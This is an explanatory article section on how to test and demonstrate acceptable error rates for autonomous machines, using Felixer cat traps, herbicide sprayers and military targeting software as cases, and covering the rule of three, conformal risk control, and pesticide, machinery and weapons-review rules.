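The cases suggest that people defer to machines when they have little time. The Patriot crew had been taught to trust the system, and some Maven users reportedly trusted it to do something it was not designed for. Neither account gives the share of machine proposals that people reject, so the cases don't show how often people defer. Both also concern mistakes that led to investigations, so they don't show how often deference turns out well.

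A reviewer with no other information can reasonably defer to software that is usually right, because overruling it at random will cause more errors than it prevents. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to consult something else. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are based on outdated records. Reviewers who reread the same records will approve all ten, however carefully they read. If they compare each record with a recent image and catch 90% of the outdated ones, they will approve one of the ten.

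Independent checks take staff as well as time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Torpey reports that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that pace, ten people splitting the work around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each target, and one person 86 seconds. That might be enough time to find a school on Google Maps once, but nobody could keep up that pace for 1,000 targets.

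## How can an acceptable error rate be demonstrated?

A reviewer with 86 seconds for each target will miss some mistakes, so an army striking at that pace needs to know beforehand how often its software proposes a wrong target. Farmers and rangers need to know the same about machines that act without a reviewer. They can't get this error rate from an accuracy figure alone, such as the COTSbot's 99%.

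### What a testable requirement states

A requirement for a Felixer trap in Tasmania could state that the trap must identify a Tasmanian devil as a target in at most 0.5% of passes on forest tracks, in conservative mode and with a named software version. Tests would have to show this with 95% confidence. The requirement specifies a class (devils), a maximum rate (0.5%), a unit (each pass), the conditions of use and a confidence level. If any of these is missing, two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same trap.

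The unit is easy to overlook. A rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds negligible, but a million decisions at that rate still produce

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 wrong actions.

Suppose a sprayer wrongly sprays 1 soybean plant in 10,000, in a field with 300,000 plants per hectare. It will wrongly spray 30 plants per hectare, or 1,200 an hour if it covers 40 hectares an hour. A farmer whose soybeans tolerate the herbicide can ignore these errors. A requirement should limit errors per unit over which the harm accumulates, which might be per hectare for wasted herbicide and per year for deaths in a small population of devils.

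### The rule of three

Testers often report that a machine made no errors at all, but the true error rate may still be well above zero. If the machine has a probability *p* of acting wrongly in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

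*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies to the Felixer because in several trials the trap never identified certain species as targets. Two of these trials took place in Western Australia. *Felixer™ feral cat grooming trap trials in the presence of northern quolls* (Dunlop, Birch and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of three traps in the Pilbara region, and *Felixer™ Grooming Trap Non-Target Safety Trial* (Chambers, Dunlop and Wayne, 2020) describes the test on numbats at Perth Zoo. The limits below come from the exact equation.

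| Animals never identified as targets | Passes | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-nosed potoroos, Tasmania | 6 | 39% |
| Eastern bettongs, Tasmania | 39 | 7.4% |
| Burrowing bettongs, South Australia | 165 | 1.8% |
| Northern quolls, Pilbara | 226 | 1.3% |
| Numbats, Perth Zoo | 793 | 0.38% |
| All non-targets, South Australia | 1,024 | 0.29% |

In the Tasmanian trial, Rickards and colleagues examined the danger from the poison only for native species that the trap misidentified in more than 5% of passes. They did not examine it for eastern bettongs, which the trap never misidentified in 39 passes. But 39 error-free passes cannot rule out an error rate of 7.4%, and ruling out 5% would have taken 59. The researchers advised caution about the small samples and pointed to better results for related species. The results for burrowing bettongs in South Australia are reassuring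 if eastern bettongs have much the same build and gait.

Showing that a machine errs less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 trials if it makes no errors, and about 47,000 if it makes one. In South Australia, 20 traps took six weeks to record 1,024 non-target passes. At that rate, they would have needed more than three years to record 30,000.

Such a test also rejects good machines. A machine whose true error rate is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need either a machine far better than the limit or a longer test that allows a few errors. They also have to fix the length of the test in advance, because a bad machine will eventually pass if they keep restarting until they get a clean run.

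The South Australian trial also shows why the unit matters. Moseby and colleagues followed good practice by setting their criteria beforehand, requiring more than 60% "activation by targets" and less than 5% "non-target activations". The traps fired at 33 of 43 passing cats, or 77%. With so few cats, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 87%, so the result only just clears the first criterion. The second criterion could mean the share of non-target passes that set off a trap, or the share of all shots that were fired at non-targets. The traps fired at no non-targets in 1,024 passes, which puts the share of passes well below 5%. However, there were only 33 shots, so the true share of shots fired at non-targets could be as high as 8.7%.

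### When passes are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each pass is an independent trial, but the 793 numbat passes came from only four captive adult males, each kept in a pen with a trap for at least four days. If one numbat in 20 had a build or gait that the trap misclassified as a cat's, there would be an 81% chance that a sample of four included no such animal, and recording more passes by the same four would not change that.

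Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If each animal passes *m* times on average, and ρ measures how alike one animal's passes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

effective number of passes = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.01, the 793 passes are equivalent to about 267 independent passes, and the upper limit rises from 0.38% to 1.1%. With ρ at 0.1, they are equivalent to 38, and the limit is 7.5%. If each animal always produced the same result, there would be only four independent trials, and the limit would be 53%. Nobody has measured ρ for numbats, and the formula is only approximate with so few animals.

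Chambers and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the trap "presents no risk to numbats". The passes alone do not support so strong a statement, but the sensor records strengthen the case. In 776 of the 793 passes, the numbat set off the bottom beam, which can block firing. In the other 17 it set off a side beam, apparently by standing on its hind legs or raising its tail. Walking numbats are too low to fit the profile, whether in the wild or among the four in the zoo. The northern quolls in the Pilbara likewise crossed only the bottom beam 99% of the time. A physical explanation like this can be stronger evidence than several hundred more passes by the same animals.

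Wild animals can also trigger the same trap repeatedly. Two of the 20 traps in South Australia accounted for 78% of the 358 bird detections, because willie wagtails and a few other species kept standing in front of them.

Pooling species can hide a high error rate for one of them and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Dunlop and colleagues recorded 1,305 triggers, and the trap identified only cats as targets. Without the 25 cat passes, the pooled upper limit on the error rate is about 0.23%. But 27% of the triggers showed no animal, and about a third showed birds. Euros, the kangaroos mentioned earlier, made up 1%, or about 13 passes, so the upper limit for them is about 21%. An armed trap in the later Strzelecki Desert trial shot a euro.

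The measured error rate also depends on which activations are counted. The Tasmanian traps recorded 6,650 activations, and Rickards and colleagues excluded about a third because people, vehicles, litter or vegetation had caused them or nobody could identify the cause. That makes sense for comparing species, but an armed trap has to classify a blurred animal as a target or not, even if nobody can identify it later. A test of the whole machine should therefore report the excluded activations separately.

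### Testing in stages

Developers can collect much of this evidence before the machine is able to do harm, then add the riskier parts one at a time.

Trials start with the actuator disabled, as in the Felixer's photo-only mode. Dunlop and colleagues put one or two ordinary wildlife cameras beside each trap to check what had triggered it. Separate cameras are useful because a sensor leaves no record of an animal it fails to detect. This stage tests the machine's decisions, but it cannot show what the gel or herbicide would have hit.

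Physical markers can show what a machine acted on. Researchers in Arkansas dyed their herbicide blue, and the gel fired by Felixer traps in South Australia contained red dye. One radio-collared cat died the day after a trap fired at it, and the dye on its fur tied the death to the trap. The team found another collared cat badly decayed about two weeks after a trap had fired at a similar-looking cat, and could count it only as a likely kill. People therefore have to look for a marker soon after the machine acts.

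Testers also need to know that the machine was able to act. Moseby and colleagues pushed a cat-shaped plastic template in front of every trap at the start and end of the trial to check that the trap fired. Without this check, testers could mistake a jammed trap for one that correctly spares other animals.

The next tests should include cases chosen for their difficulty, such as the quolls and devils in Tasmania, because a test without them would miss the worst errors. Captive animals let Rickards and colleagues choose a range of ages, sizes and sexes. Testers should report the results for hard cases separately, because a test full of them overstates the average error rate.

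Sensor logs can reveal near misses that a count of correct decisions leaves out. One euro in the Pilbara broke both side beams, as a cat would. The trap didn't fire because one beam hit the animal's head and the other its flank, at distances that differed too much, and because the animal wasn't moving smoothly enough. This counts as a correct decision, but the euro passed part of the test for a cat, which is a reason to study more euros before arming the trap. Developers could also move templates shaped like a young devil and a crouching kangaroo past the sensors at different speeds.

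A limited release then exposes the machine to real conditions while limiting the damage it can do. The COTSbot team had a person approve each injection at this stage. A Felixer's magazine holds up to 20 cartridges, so however badly the software performs, one trap can fire at no more than 20 animals before someone reloads it. Users can lower that limit by loading fewer cartridges and visiting more often, provided the trap still works properly with a partly filled magazine.

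Monitoring continues after general release, when the number of encounters becomes large. Rickards and colleagues cite records up to March 2022 from the online system that stores Felixer data. Traps across Australia had identified 1.6% of 8,419 kangaroo passes and 1.6% of 11,535 wallaby passes as targets. The Tasmanian trial's figure of 6.7% for eastern grey kangaroos came from only 45 passes, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 18%. The national figures are much more precise, though they pool several species and sites.

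Monitoring works best with a stopping rule that people agree on beforehand. Suppose a developer promises at most 1 wrong action in 10,000, and the machines make 20,000 decisions a week. At that rate, two errors a week are expected, and six or more would occur in fewer than 2% of weeks. The operators could agree to switch the machines off if they find six or more in a week. This requires that they can find the errors. Photographing every trigger makes this possible for a trap, but a count of carcasses would miss a poisoned animal that dies out of sight.

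After a software update, the earlier evidence may no longer apply, because the new version may make different decisions. Repeating 30,000 field trials for every update is impractical, but developers can run the new version on stored sensor data. The Felixer saves the time and distance at which each beam detected an animal, so a computer could apply revised rules to every past encounter and list the decisions that changed. People would then review those cases and test the affected species again. This method can't test a version that needs a new sensor, because the old records contain no data from that sensor. If developers repeatedly adjust the software to the same records, its results on those records will also overstate its accuracy, so they need to set some records aside for testing.

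Other changes can matter as much as software changes. Most calculations of the danger to wildlife assume 8 mg of poison in each cartridge, but Moseby and colleagues used 12 mg. One cartridge at the larger dose puts devils weighing up to 2.9 kg at serious risk, instead of 1.9 kg, and that range includes newly independent young. A safety case for the 8 mg cartridge would therefore not cover the 12 mg one, even if the trap recognised animals in the same way.

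### Conformal risk control

Developers can also build an error limit into the choice of decision threshold. In the earlier example of a sprayer among protected plants, engineers capped the error rate at 1% by choosing the threshold that only 20 of 2,000 images exceeded. That is slightly too lenient, because they fitted the threshold to those particular images. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this. It has three steps:

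1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each example. Here it is 1 if the machine would spray the protected plant and 0 if it would not. The loss must never increase as the threshold rises.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (total loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable average loss.

Adding 1 counts the next plant as if the machine were certain to spray it. With 2,000 images and α at 1%, the total loss can be at most 0.01 × 2,001 − 1 = 19.01, so the engineers must choose a threshold that no more than 19 images exceed, rather than the 20 that 1% of 2,000 would allow.

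If the next protected plant comes from the same source as the images, the probability that the machine sprays it is then at most 1%. This probability is an average over all the sets of 2,000 images that the engineers might have collected. With the set they actually have, there is about a 47% chance in this example that the error rate exceeds 1%. To be 95% confident that it doesn't, the engineers can allow at most 12 images above the threshold.

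Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than the rule of three but needs less data. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 examples, about a third as many. It also works with losses that aren't yes-or-no, such as the share of protected plants sprayed in a field. Each field then counts as one example, which accounts for the similarity between plants in the same field, but a 1% limit would require data from at least 99 fields.

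The guarantee fails under distribution shift. Suppose all the held-out images show plants in full light, where the machine sprays 1% of them. In use, a quarter of the plants stand in shade, and the machine sprays 20% of those. The overall rate is

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%.

The engineers could not detect this problem from the calculation. If the held-out set includes some shaded plants and the engineers know how common shade is at the new site, they can give those images more weight. They can't do this for a kind of plant missing from the set. Similarly, a Felixer threshold calibrated in the South Australian desert would carry no guarantee for Tasmanian devils, because none live there.

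### Pesticide rules

The Australian pesticide regulator's 0.5% limit for Felixers is unusual among the rules for these machines because it caps how often a machine may identify the wrong thing as a target. The European 5% limit instead applies to the share of non-food plastic in a stream of material.

Demonstrating even the 0.5% limit with 95% confidence takes 598 error-free passes. The traps in South Australia averaged about 17 non-target passes each in two weeks, the minimum survey period. With no errors in 17 passes, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%. Operators at sites with few passes therefore have to rely largely on trials elsewhere, and on the physical reasons why a local species does or doesn't fit the profile.

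The New South Wales Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* requires armed traps to be at least 150 metres from homes and other occupied buildings, 20 metres from waterways and domestic water supplies, and 5 metres from public roads. Users must check each trap at least every two months, or every four months in remote areas that vehicles can't reach. They must warn landholders within a kilometre at least three days ahead.

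A distance is easier to check than an error rate, because an inspector can measure it with a tape. But a trap 150 metres from a house may still shoot a pet, since cats roam further than that. The order sets no maximum error rate of its own, but it binds users to the national permit and requires them to report any non-target animal that a cartridge kills. These reports would be more informative if users also had to report how many animals had passed, because three deaths in 300 passes call for a different response from three in 30,000.

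### Machinery and vehicle standards

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, although some provisions took effect earlier. Until that date, manufacturers work under a 2006 directive. The new regulation requires them to assess risks and meet a long list of safety requirements. For pesticide sprayers, these include depositing the product on target areas and limiting losses elsewhere, but the regulation gives no percentage for either.

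Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. According to a summary from the European Parliament, an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A camera system performs a safety function if it stops a sprayer when someone steps in front of it, but not if it only finds weeds. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that developers train once and then leave unchanged.

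Technical standards do contain failure rates, but these cover equipment faults rather than recognition errors. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety functions of machine controls. At its performance level d, dangerous failures must average less than one per million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that by running the machine would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, so engineers calculate the rate from the reliability and layout of the components. If a camera works properly but its software mistakes a crouching worker for a sack, no component has failed, and the calculated rate does not include the mistake.

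Farm machinery has its own standards. ISO 25119 grades control systems on a similar scale. ISO 18497, which ISO reissued in four parts in 2024, covers automated and autonomous machines, including how they detect obstacles, where they may operate and how manufacturers should verify their safety. Both standards are about protecting people, so a sprayer that misses half the pigweed in a field could still meet them.

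Carmakers have gone furthest in dealing with machines that do harm while working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, for example a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Under it, developers search for the conditions that trigger these errors, and set acceptance criteria and targets for testing. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this work to AI, including the choice of training data and monitoring in use. Neither document prescribes one acceptable error rate. Both apply to road vehicles, but a sprayer or trap manufacturer could use the same method for errors such as mistaking a Tasmanian devil for a cat because of how it walks.

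### Weapons reviews

The law of war also prescribes a review process. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify how to test the weapon or how often it may strike the wrong thing, and states need not publish their reviews. For a weapon that recognises its own targets, reviewers can hardly answer the legal question without knowing how often it misidentifies civilian objects that resemble those targets.

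The United States has not joined the protocol, but the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review before formal development of most new autonomous weapons and another before fielding, along with approval by senior officials. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as an order to rewrite the directive. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still called the update pending. The requirements above come from the January 2023 text.

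That text sets no maximum error rate. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the "establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so numbers may exist for particular weapons. It also states that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. This leaves officials to decide the trade-off between wrong actions and missed targets.

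The directive is much more detailed about testing. Weapons must go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and how people use it. If developers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work, and each new operating state needs its own tests. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended targets or surroundings change substantially. The same rule might be useful when a Felixer is moved from the desert to Tasmania.

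Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, but they still need testing. For other weapons, officials can ask for a waiver of the review in urgent military need. The directive also requires tests showing that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. Quick reprogramming lets an army correct a dangerous mistake, but it leaves less time to collect evidence about the corrected version.

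The directive's definition of error also limits what its tests can establish. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable collateral damage. Under this definition, testers compare the weapon's behaviour with the intended targets, which may not be legitimate under the law of war. If commanders choose a building because an old record calls it a barracks, and the weapon hits it, a tester could score the strike as a success even though the building is now a school.
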